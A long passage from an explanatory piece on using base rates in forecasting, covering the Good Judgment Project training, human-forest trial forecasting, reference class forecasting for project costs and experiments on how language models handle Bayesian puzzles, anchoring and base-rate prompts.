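The Good Judgment Project, a research team at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere, taught people to look for base rates themselves, whereas Woerner provided them. From 2011 to 2015 the project took part in forecasting tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test or Silvio Berlusconi's departure as prime minister of Italy, and could revise their estimates until the question closed.

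*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training that some of these volunteers were randomly assigned to receive. It took no more than an hour and taught people to find comparison classes and their base rates, average independent estimates, use statistical models where they existed, extrapolate cautiously from the past, and watch for common biases. The trainers summarized these lessons with the acronym CHAMP, in which C stood for comparison classes. Later versions, called CHAMPS KNOW, added lessons on updating forecasts in proportion to the evidence, reviewing past mistakes, and political reasoning.

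Trained volunteers did better than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. (The abstract gives a range of 6% to 11%.) In the second year, the average Brier score was 0.39 without training and 0.34 with it. The tournament used the original version of the score, which adds the squared errors on Yes and No and so runs from 0 to 2. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.50.

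*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analyses the first two years and reports that training improved the volunteers' calibration and resolution. The improvement in resolution counts against the idea that they became more accurate merely by sticking closer to base rates. A forecaster who did that would gain calibration but lose resolution by missing what was special about each case.

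The timing of the gains is also informative. Mellers and colleagues thought that training might help most soon after a question opened, by making people consider several reference classes, and less as news came in. For questions open at least a month, they compared forecasts from the first week, the middle two weeks and the last week. These are the average scores in the first year for people who worked alone, some of whom could see how other people's forecasts were distributed:

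| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

There isn't much support for the idea that training helps mainly at the start. Among people who didn't see the crowd's forecasts, training improved the score by 0.04 in the first week and 0.02 in the last, as you would expect if base rates matter less once there is plenty of evidence. But among those who did see them, the gain was largest in the last week, and in the second year training helped significantly only in the middle period.

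Training did no harm in the last week, which matters more for anchoring. The evidence about the case is usually strongest then, so an anchored forecaster would lose the most accuracy. Mellers and colleagues' figures allow five comparisons between trained and untrained people in that week, including people who worked in teams. The trained people had better scores in four and tied in the fifth.

Trained people also revised their forecasts more often. Chang and colleagues found that they made more forecasts per question than untrained people in every year, averaging 4.27 versus 1.90 in the third. People who stuck to their first number wouldn't do this, although a count of revisions doesn't show how large each one was. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they accounted for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

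### How much of the gain came from base rates

The training had several parts, and most of the evidence about each part is indirect. In the first year, some volunteers received a different course, *scenario training*, which taught them to imagine best and worst cases, question their assumptions and look for the main causes of an event. It resembled the training that intelligence analysts already received. Among people who worked alone and had answered more than 30 questions, Chang and colleagues found that scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, a difference that was not significant.

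Mellers and colleagues found a significant advantage for probability training in the same year, using a larger sample that also included people in teams and people who saw the crowd's forecasts. But a course with no lesson on reference classes produced much of the same gain. That course did include a warning against predicting too much change, which gave people some of the information a base rate would, since most political arrangements last from one month to the next.

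In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained people to tick which of the ten principles they had used when they explained a forecast. People ticked comparison classes for only 580 of the 6,714 explanations, and hunting for the right information for 2,992. Forecasts explained with comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, better than the 0.37 for explanations with no box ticked and the 0.49 for the untrained group. In an analysis of all ten principles together, comparison classes were the only one significantly associated with better accuracy. One of the four political principles, considering other perspectives, was associated with significantly worse accuracy, and the other three, taken as a group, had no significant association with accuracy.

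The averages for each box can mislead, however. Post-mortem analysis had by far the worst average, 1.04, which Chang and colleagues attribute to people doing post-mortems after they have been wrong. Comparison classes could look more helpful than they are, because better forecasters may like them more, or people may use them mostly when a good class is easy to find. The researchers partly addressed this by adjusting scores for the difficulty of each question, but they did not randomly assign anyone to use comparison classes. They warn against concluding that the other principles played no role and suggest testing each one separately.

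Chang and colleagues also give an example from outside the tournament. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction. The researchers count 26 of 194 countries (13%) that had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including 3 of 18 (17%) in the Middle East. They say there is no record of the analysts considering such a rate. To go from 13% to 95% confidence, the analysts needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 120.

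The 13% base rate wouldn't have shown that the analysts were wrong. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, which puts it in a smaller class of countries, presumably with a higher rate. But any plausible base rate would have prompted them to ask whether their evidence was a hundred times more likely if the weapons existed than if they didn't.

### Seeing other people's forecasts

Unlike a base rate, the crowd's forecasts also reflected other people's reading of the news. Volunteers who saw these forecasts were more accurate than people who worked entirely alone, although Mellers and colleagues had worried that seeing them would lead to mindless herding. People who discussed questions in teams were more accurate still.

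In the table, seeing the crowd's forecasts improved untrained people's scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, while trained people's scores improved by 0.02 to 0.06. One possible reason is that the training had taught people to average estimates, so they knew how to use the crowd's forecasts. The difference between the groups is only a pattern in averages, and the researchers don't report a test of it for that year.

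The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show how far any one person moved toward the crowd. To measure that, a researcher needs each person's forecast from before and after they saw the other number. Suppose you say 20%, see that a crowd or a computer model says 60%, and change your answer to 30%, a quarter of the way there. As with a departure from a base rate, the move improves your score on average if the true rate is above 25%, the midpoint between your two forecasts. A forecaster can move the same distance toward good advice and bad advice, so a researcher needs the outcomes of many questions to judge whether the person could tell them apart.

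Computer models are a natural source of such advice in fields with long, regular records, but they are less promising in geopolitics. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, calls geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because the data are hard to quantify and the reference classes elusive. People therefore usually make the forecasts, though algorithms are useful for combining them. A statistical model needs past cases to count, so it is no better placed than a person if nobody can say which past crises resemble the current one.

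### Letting forecasters choose the cases

Clinical trials have much better records than political crises, but it is difficult to decide which of the many records to use. Pavel Atanasov, Regina Joseph and several other researchers developed a method called the *human forest* for this purpose. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, the name comes from the *random forest*, a statistical model made of many classification trees. Each tree repeatedly divides past cases by their features, such as type of cancer and then size of trial, until each branch holds similar cases. The model places a new case on a branch of every tree and bases its prediction on how often the event happened in those branches.

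Each tree in a random forest in effect picks a reference class, and the forest averages over many. In a human forest, each forecaster builds a reference class from a database of historical cases and sees how often the outcome occurred, and the method combines the results. Forecasters choose features based on what they know or believe matters, while a random forest learns from training data which features to divide by.

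This method makes it hard to neglect the base rate, because the forecast starts from a frequency that the forecaster has looked up. Someone who thinks a trial is special has to narrow the class, for instance to trials by experienced sponsors, and the database then shows whether such trials succeed more often. But the database doesn't record some evidence, such as this morning's news that two patients fell ill. A forecaster who relies on the frequency alone will miss that evidence, however well chosen the class.

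Narrowing the reference class also leaves fewer cases to count, so each forecaster must decide how narrow to make it. Averaging across many forecasters reduces the effect of one person's bad choice, but it doesn't help if everyone makes the same bad choice.

A later project applied the method to COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. Its abstract, Pandemic PACT's *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials*, describes a tournament planned for 2020 to 2021, in which volunteers of any background received training and regular feedback. The questions had deadlines, such as whether an effective vaccine would exist in 9, 12 or 18 months. Deadlines make it harder to calculate a base rate from past cases, because many recent trials haven't finished.

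Suppose a database has 100 past trials and you want to know what share advance to the next stage within a year. Sixty started over a year ago, of which 15 advanced in their first six months and another 15 in the next six. The other 40 started only six months ago, and 10 have advanced so far. Dividing the 40 successes by all 100 trials gives 40%, but that counts the 30 newer trials that haven't advanced yet as failures. Methods from *survival analysis* count each trial only for as long as it has been observed. In the first six months, 25 of 100 trials advanced, leaving 75%. In the second six months, 15 of the 45 remaining older trials advanced, leaving two-thirds of that 75%, or 50%, so the base rate for advancing within a year is also 50%. The time-specific version of the human forest uses this method so that forecasters see the right figure.

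Both abstracts describe plans and report no results. *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) compares the method with a random forest on these trials. The plans for the cancer trials also included a hybrid of people and machines and a comparison of subject experts with generalists. The comparison with a random forest is demanding because the model also starts from historical frequencies. If people forecast better, it must be because they choose or combine reference classes better, and not simply because they remembered to look at the record.

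### Investors and their comparison cases

Investors usually have no such database, so they draw comparison cases from memory. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity decisions in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012) and found that forming a reference class of similar investments worked better than using a few analogies the decision maker already knew. Forecasters asked to come up with their own base rates may likewise offer only two or three memorable cases, which are probably not typical. In a second study, Lovallo and colleagues compared ways of predicting film revenues, including a new method they call similarity-based forecasting.

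*Bias busters* (McKinsey, 2018) describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. A group first forecast the return on an investment the company already held, working step by step through what had to happen for it to meet its targets. The median forecast was about 50%. The same people then filled out a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, including their average returns and relative quality. Their forecast had been more than double the return on the most similar investments.

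Like Seymour Fox on Kahneman's textbook team, the investors could produce the relevant history once somebody asked for it. The exercise shows that the two methods gave very different answers, but not which was more accurate, because nobody knew yet how the investment would turn out and a good investment can return more than is usual for its class. The investors' mistake was to forecast twice the usual return without noticing that they needed a reason for it.

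### Optimism about a field trial

People sometimes barely change their forecasts after seeing discouraging information. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023) asked 280 people to predict the results of an experiment in Pakistan. About half were university faculty, and most of the rest were graduate students or research staff. Members of a provincial assembly recorded messages, which an automated system played to constituents by phone. Some constituents could answer a question by pressing a key, and some got a second call describing what the politician had done in response. The researchers measured whether the calls changed people's opinion of the politician and the government, and whether voters became more likely to hold the politician accountable.

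The calls had almost no effect. The forecasters expected improvements of 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but the real effects were between −0.02 and 0.02. The researchers had also found no significant effect in an earlier pilot with one politician and 1,200 households.

Before predicting the effects, half the forecasters read that a pilot had taken place, but not what it had found. Ahrenshop and colleagues expected this to make them more optimistic, since funders rarely pay to expand a failed pilot, but it made no difference. The forecasters saw the pilot's results only after their first prediction, which they could then revise. Ahrenshop and colleagues report that people stayed too optimistic even when they knew about the null results.

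The experiment gives a clearer test on another question, how many households would cooperate. Half the forecasters predicted this after seeing the pilot's results and half before. The first group had also already predicted the effects, which the researchers thought unlikely to matter. Seeing the pilot's disappointing results lowered people's forecasts. Those who had seen them predicted that 46% of households would answer the phone and that 47% of those who answered would go on to answer the question, compared with 51% and 55% among those who had not.

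After learning that the pilot had failed, the forecasters lowered both predictions. This made their forecast of how many people would answer the phone less accurate, and their forecast of how many of those people would answer the question more accurate. The actual figures were 73% and 24%. The forecasters hadn't learned why the pilot failed, and they seem to have lowered everything a little. A historical result helps most when it concerns the same quantity that people have to predict.

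Experts changed their predictions least. Among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with research on technology and governance, seeing the null results lowered the prediction for answering the question from 56% to 40%. Those who said they were familiar stayed at about 53%, much further from the truth. However, the paper describes its four-point familiarity scale inconsistently. The text says 4 means most familiar, but a chart caption says 1 does. If the researchers coded the answers the wrong way round, the finding about experts would be reversed.

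Ahrenshop and colleagues think the forecasters should have been more sceptical from the start. About half of randomised trials in economics find no significant effect, as do nearly half of those in one leading political science journal and around a third in two others. They conclude that someone with no special insight should predict an effect of zero, but their figures don't quite support that. If a third to a half of published trials find no significant effect, at least half do find one, and a forecaster who used this base rate would expect a positive effect more often than not. Unpublished trials probably include more failures, which would lower the right forecast, but nobody has counted them here.

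A pilot can also be non-significant without having found zero effect. For the basic call, the pilot's three estimates were 0.09, −0.05 and 0.12, which average about 0.05, while the forecasters' average for the same outcomes was about 0.07. Someone who had trusted the pilot's numbers for these outcomes would have been nearly as wrong as the forecasters. For the follow-up call, the pilot averaged 0.03 and the forecasters 0.08, so the pilot would have been a better guide.

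The pilot was a single result from nearly the same programme in the same country, so it is closer to case-specific evidence than to a base rate. The experiment shows that forecasters, and perhaps experts in particular, can discount relevant past results. It is weaker evidence of how they would use an actual base rate, such as the share of similar programmes that had worked after a failed pilot.

### Forecasting what projects will cost

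For large projects, the outside view has become a formal procedure called *reference class forecasting*. Collins, in *The outside view*, describes it as basing a forecast on how a broader class of projects turned out, then adjusting cautiously for unique features. Companies in oil, chemicals and mining have long compared their cost estimates with the costs of similar completed projects, according to *Reference class forecasting* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

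Planners often turn the record into an *uplift*, a percentage they add to the original estimate. Suppose that of 20 past railway projects, 10 cost no more than 20% above their first estimate and 16 cost no more than 50% above it. A government that accepts an even chance of going over budget would add 20% to the estimate for its next project. If it wants an 80% chance of staying within budget, it would add 50%. The government can choose how much risk to take because it has the full record and not just an average.

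The same method works for revenue. *Looking Outside*, an article in the magazine strategy+business, describes an investor who asked for an outside-view check on a proposed railway called the A-Train. An analyst compared the railway's passenger forecast with benchmark cases and found that a shortfall of 15% or more was 16 times as likely as the official forecast implied. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the official forecast must have put that risk at no more than about 6%. The investor declined to fund the project.

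The A-Train's planners thought they had used comparison cases too, but they cited a handful of forecasts for similar earlier projects and couldn't show that those forecasts had been accurate. If the earlier planners were also too optimistic, matching their forecasts repeats the error. A useful reference class consists of actual results, and ideally of how far each fell short of its forecast.

The investor's refusal is a practical success for the method, but it isn't evidence that the analyst's numbers were right. Testing accuracy would require many projects with known final costs and with both an ordinary estimate and a reference-class estimate recorded in advance. The best test would include projects that went ahead under the ordinary estimate, because otherwise the reference-class forecast can influence the result.

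The main objection to uplifts is that a budget affects what a project costs, whereas a base rate for Russian missile tests has no effect on whether Russia tests a missile. Contractors who know that the government has set aside an extra 50% have less reason to economise, and managers may treat the larger budget as the amount they are expected to spend. Final costs would then be close to the uplifted estimate, which would look like good forecasting, and the overruns would go into the record that planners use for the next project. Planners who want a project approved can also lower their first estimate to make room for the uplift. The funder can reduce the first problem by holding the extra money itself and releasing it only when the project team shows that the money is needed. To address the second, it would also have to check the original estimate.

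## Probability puzzles and irrelevant numbers given to language models

Probability puzzles show how much weight a base rate deserves, which studies of real events rarely do. A researcher can also give a language model thousands of puzzles, each in a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

Early language models made some of the same mistakes as people. As Jhang recounts, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3 committed the conjunction fallacy, rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. A year later, Shenxiong Li and Huaxia Rui found that models partly followed Bayes' theorem and partly judged by resemblance, as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did with Tom W. Those models are now several generations old, and by 2026 Pegah Imannezhad and colleagues found that GPT-5 broke rules of probability in 18.8% of its judgments, compared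 with 58.5% for people.

### When the problem supplies every number

In October and November 2026, Jhang tested six set-ups: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off.

Each of 20 invented scenarios was used with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and with two versions of a test. One was the test from the first section. The other flags 80% of true cases and 5% of the others, so the correct probabilities after a positive result are 13.9%, 64% and 87.3%, respectively. Half the problems used percentages and half used counts out of 10,000. The prompts also stated that the person was picked at random from those who tested positive, which removes much of the ambiguity that critics found in the human puzzles.

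The slope in the table is the weight on the base rate, which should be 1. The error is the average distance from the right answer in percentage points. Both are for problems stated in percentages.

| Model | Slope, one answer | Error, one answer | Slope, five guesses | Error, five guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 1.00 | under 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
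| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | under 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

When Jhang asked for one answer, every model gave the base rate almost exactly the right weight. This left no room for improvement from stating the problem in counts, which nearly tripled the success rate of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students. Jhang had planned formal tests for base-rate neglect but dropped them after a pilot in which all 48 single answers from each model fell within one point of the correct answer.

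Jhang also asked for five guesses with weights and took the weighted average. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the same number five times. Sonnet 5.5 spread its guesses out, and the slope fell to 0.94. This may be because guesses have much more room to be too high than too low when the right answer is 8.3%, so averaging them pushes the answer up. The result looks like mild base-rate neglect, although the same model gets the problem exactly right when it gives one number.

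### Room to do the sum

Jhang then embedded the numbers in short stories and gave eight of these to five models, four of which answered without reasoning. The reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, was off by an average of 0.07 points when it gave a single answer. The others were off by 11 points (Google's Gemma 4 26B), 16 (GPT-4o mini), 24 (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5) and 26 (Qwen3-8B). These averages include some questions with unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13. On the ordinary percentage scale, Qwen3-8B had an error of 37 points, compared with 0.02 on the first set of problems.

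Jhang ran the second test through a different service and with reworded problems, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But the answer format probably mattered a lot. The first prompt specified only the format of the last line, which left the model room to write out a calculation even with the reasoning mode off.

A later experiment supports this explanation. On new problems, four models without reasoning were off by 5.1 points on average when they answered directly and by 0.8 when the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic. The error rose to 7.8 points when the prompt instead asked for several candidate answers, and to 10.5 when it also asked for weights.

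When these models get a problem wrong, they often repeat a number from it, like the people who answered 80% to the taxicab problem. On the percentage scale, 14 of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers to the stories repeated the base rate or one of the test's two percentages. Jhang tried to prevent this by having four models answer on a scale from 0 to 13. The share of responses that repeated a number from the problem fell from 31% to 1%, but the average error rose by almost 7 points. The models therefore seem to copy numbers because they can't do the calculation, and their answers get worse when they have no familiar number to copy.

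Another of Jhang's templates, which resembles the standard advice to forecasters, told the model to write down a prior, then the shift due to the evidence, then a final estimate, and not to copy the percentages in the story. Nemotron's error fell from 24 points to 17, but Gemma's rose from 11 to 15 and GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25. Qwen3-8B's hardly changed. Starting from the base rate and adjusting only helps if the adjustment is the right size, which in these problems depends on a multiplication that is hard to do intuitively.

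Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models can keep updating probabilities as results accumulate. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible laboratory measurements, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. The model received the initial probability of each class, the full statistical description of each measurement and the results so far, and had to estimate how likely each class now was.

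Five models answered without reasoning, writing only the text needed to state the probabilities. Within a few measurements, their answers were far from correct. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end, the probability each model gave the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian who also chose which measurements to make.

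With reasoning on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer however many measurements there were. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version, no formula gives the probabilities, so they have to be estimated by simulation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and identified that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and sometimes made up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

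### A prior that vanished

In the experiments by Jhang and by Filbry and colleagues, the prior was given as a number. Models can behave differently when the prior is their own opinion. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them and looks for results that change its beliefs. The original system measures a belief by asking the model 30 times whether a hypothesis is true and counting the answers.

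In a test added in February 2026, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The model's belief in it started at 0.96 and dropped to 0.51 after they showed it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it. They concluded that the model had ignored its prior and relied entirely on the text in the prompt. Their system avoids this by pooling the model's answers from before and after it sees the evidence. For example, if the model answers "true" 29 times out of 30 before and 15 times out of 30 after, the pooled belief is 44 out of 60, or 73%. In the test, the method gave 0.74.

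If the 50 facts really balance, their combined likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' theorem the belief should stay at 0.96. The model's own answer instead puts a weight of about 0.01 on the prior, and the pooled answer puts a weight of about 0.33 on it. Pooling averages the prior with the evidence, which is the mistake Bar-Hillel's subjects made with two witnesses.

Some drop may have been right, though. A person who is 96% sure that health predicts lifespan would expect most facts on the subject to agree, so an even split would be surprising. The split is evidence against the hypothesis unless someone chose the facts to balance. The researchers had done that, but the model may have had no way to tell. The system's standard prompt may also have contributed to the drop, since it calls for a judgment "based on the available evidence from prior experiments", which could mean leaving out background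 knowledge.

This result comes from one hypothesis and one model from 2024, so it shows that a model can discard its prior, not that current models usually do. Agarwal and colleagues infer from it that the update has to happen outside the model. Filbry and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite for reasoning models, which did about as well in their tests when they updated on their own as when an outside program controlled the update. Both may be right about the models they tested. Filbry and colleagues still recommend keeping a written record of the current probabilities, which would also help prevent a model from losing a prior that exists only in its background knowledge.

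### Random numbers and reliable-sounding ones

Jhang's anchoring experiment, from the first section, presented the same wrong figure either as a random number or as coming from a reliable source. For the random anchors, the model first had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did with the wheel of fortune. The table gives the anchoring index, where 0 means no pull toward the anchor and 1 means full pull. The brackets show 95% intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from using only 50 questions.

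| Model | "Random number" | "Reliable source" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
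| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

In the first four rows, random numbers barely changed the estimates. But when the same numbers supposedly came from a reliable source, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 moved nearly halfway toward them. Sonnet 5.5's estimates were about 49% higher after the high figure than after the low one. The average doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 moved halfway on every question or accepted the figure on half of them and ignored it on the rest.

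The last two rows are too uncertain to interpret. The two anchors for each question differ by a factor of only 2.25, so a chance change of that size in a model's guess between conversations shifts the index for that question by a whole point. Guesses vary most when a model doesn't know the answer. In the pilot, Jhang counted Qwen3-8B as already knowing the answer for 15% of its estimates and gpt-oss-120b for 40%, compared with 70% to 85% for the other models.

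That also limits what we can conclude from the stronger models' near-zero results. A random number is unlikely to influence someone who knows the answer, and Tversky and Kahneman deliberately asked about something few people knew. Nobody knows the answers to forecasting questions in advance, so the harder test is whether these models ignore random numbers when they are unsure of the answer.

A second experiment by Jhang comes closer to that, because its questions had no known answers. The models gave the probability that one of two options was better for a person in an everyday decision, such as choosing a software setting. If the prompt said that chance had made one option the current arrangement or the default, which gives no information about which option is better, the probability changed by less than 2 points on average in all six set-ups. If an independent adviser who had looked at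 the person's circumstances recommended one option instead of the other, it changed by 50 to 72 points.

Other recent findings conflict on whether better models anchor less. According to Jhang, Yiming Huang and colleagues tested 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and Yoshiki Takenami and colleagues found the same for reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the number. The studies used different tasks, and not all of them separated useless numbers from plausible ones, as the 2026 benchmark AnchorBench does.

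Jhang's results suggest that the distinction matters a great deal. The two models most influenced by the "reliable" figure were among the least influenced by the random one, so the conclusions of a study that mixed the two kinds of anchor could vary widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash's index for the "reliable" source fell from 0.22 at low reasoning effort to 0.01 at high effort. This improved its estimates because the figure was false, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model at high effort would also discount a correct figure that it needed.

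Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, combine base-rate, anchoring, sunk-cost and status-quo problems into one measure of judgment bias, so their averages can't show which mistake a model made. They report that instructions meant to reduce bias made judgment slightly worse in three models from 2024. In a different instruction against judgment bias, written for a later part of the study, they told the model that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance", which would be advice to ignore base rates if given to a forecaster.

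### When nobody supplies the likelihood ratio

Jhang's puzzles state the base rate and the strength of the evidence, so a model only has to do the arithmetic. In real questions, forecasters usually have to estimate both. If a coalition partner has just threatened to leave a government, two models could apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still disagree about how much the threat raises the chance of a collapse. A perfect score on the puzzles wouldn't show which model judged the threat better.

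Jhang's experiment with the adviser shows how much models can differ in their response to advice. With no advice, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low setting both gave probabilities near 50% on average. Switching the advice from one option to the other moved GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities by 50 points and Flash's by 66. Those shifts are roughly what you would expect if GPT-6.1 Sol treated the advice as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and Flash used a ratio of 5. The prompts didn't say how often the adviser was right, so neither response is a mistake.

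*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimate all the numbers themselves. In its scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated how likely each arrangement was, then estimated again after it was told that the woman (or the man) had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

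The answers were close to what Bayes' theorem implied from each model's own estimates, as people's had been in an earlier study with the same questions. But in at least 99% of cases the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so a correct calculation gives a 100% chance that the person who operated was the doctor, whatever the base rate. If 1% of nurses and 50% of doctors performed surgery, the ratio would be 50, and the chance that the woman was the doctor would be 96% with a base rate of 30% and 85% with a base rate of 10%.

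The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, all 210 of its answers were 100%, as its own estimates implied. When it gave the probabilities first, its median answer was 95%, which is inconsistent with the 0% it then gave for nurses. Estimating the shares first made the answers consistent with those estimates, but not necessarily more accurate.

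Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge a person who had reasoned in this way. Both models rated that person's competence and morality harshly, more so than human judges did, although the models had used the same statistics. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy. A model reviewing forecasts about groups of people might therefore mark down an analyst for using a base rate that the model would have used in its own forecast.

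Even a model's initial forecast can vary. Filbry and colleagues took questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, such as whether a Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and asked models for the probabilities of related events. They looked for contradictions, for example a model giving a 60% chance to a score of 95% or more and a 50% chance to a lower score. A bettor could sell that model both bets for a total of $1.10 and pay out at most $1.

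When the questions came in separate conversations, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models can follow the rules of probability when they can see their earlier answers, but their answers aren't reliably consistent across separate conversations. If an experiment asks for a forecast without a base rate in one conversation and with it in another, the two forecasts may differ even if the base rate had no effect. Researchers therefore need to repeat both conversations many times before attributing a difference to the base rate.

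## Instructing language models to start from a base rate

The prompts for Jhang's puzzles included the base rate. On a real question, users often don't have one to supply, but they can still ask how similar cases turned out, as Kahneman asked Seymour Fox. With a language model, this takes only an extra sentence or two in the prompt.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues ran the broadest test of this idea in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They asked four models 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and their training data ended by July 2024. A control prompt asked only for a probability. Another 37 prompts each changed one thing, such as promising the model a tip, asking it to reason step by step or telling it to use base rates.

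The Base Rate First prompt contained the question "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and an instruction to adjust that figure for the particular case. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, the model had to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen. For Multiple Reference Classes, it had to list several classes, give a probability for each, and average the probabilities, weighted by how informative each class was. Analogical Reasoning contained only a question about how one similar past event had unfolded. For Bayesian Reasoning, the model had to start from a prior and write down a new probability after each piece of information.

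The table shows how each prompt changed the Brier score compared with the control, according to the researchers' two analyses. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Change, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 45.3% | | |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | 42.7% | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base Rate First | 42.8% | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | 44.3% | −0.004 | −0.009 |
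| Analogical Reasoning | 45.8% | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. An improvement of 0.016 is therefore about 7%. In the simpler analysis, the gains from Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning remained significant after a correction for testing 37 prompts. In the main analysis, no prompt was significantly better than the control, and two were significantly worse: Bayesian Reasoning and a prompt that told the model to propose five answers and pick the best.

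Bayesian Reasoning also starts from a historical prior, so it is odd that it did so much harm. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. Double counting may have contributed. A model that starts at 20% and lists three facts, each of which seems to double the odds, ends up at 67%. If the three are the same fact in different words, the answer should be 33%. The more updates a prompt requires, the more chances the model has to make this mistake.

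Another prompt warned the models against anchoring by telling them not to let initial values or assumptions influence them. It hardly changed their accuracy, but of all 38 prompts it produced the forecasts closest to 50%. They were 11.9 points away on average, compared with 13.4 for the control and 15.9 for Base Rate First. A model told to disregard starting points may fall back on 50%, which is also an anchor.

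### Why the two analyses disagree

According to the paper, the analyses differ in how they treat repeated measurements. Each prompt has about 390 forecasts to compare with the control, because four models were each asked 100 questions and sometimes refused to answer. The simpler analysis treats these forecasts as independent. The main analysis allows for the differences from the control being larger for some questions and some models than for others, whatever the prompt.

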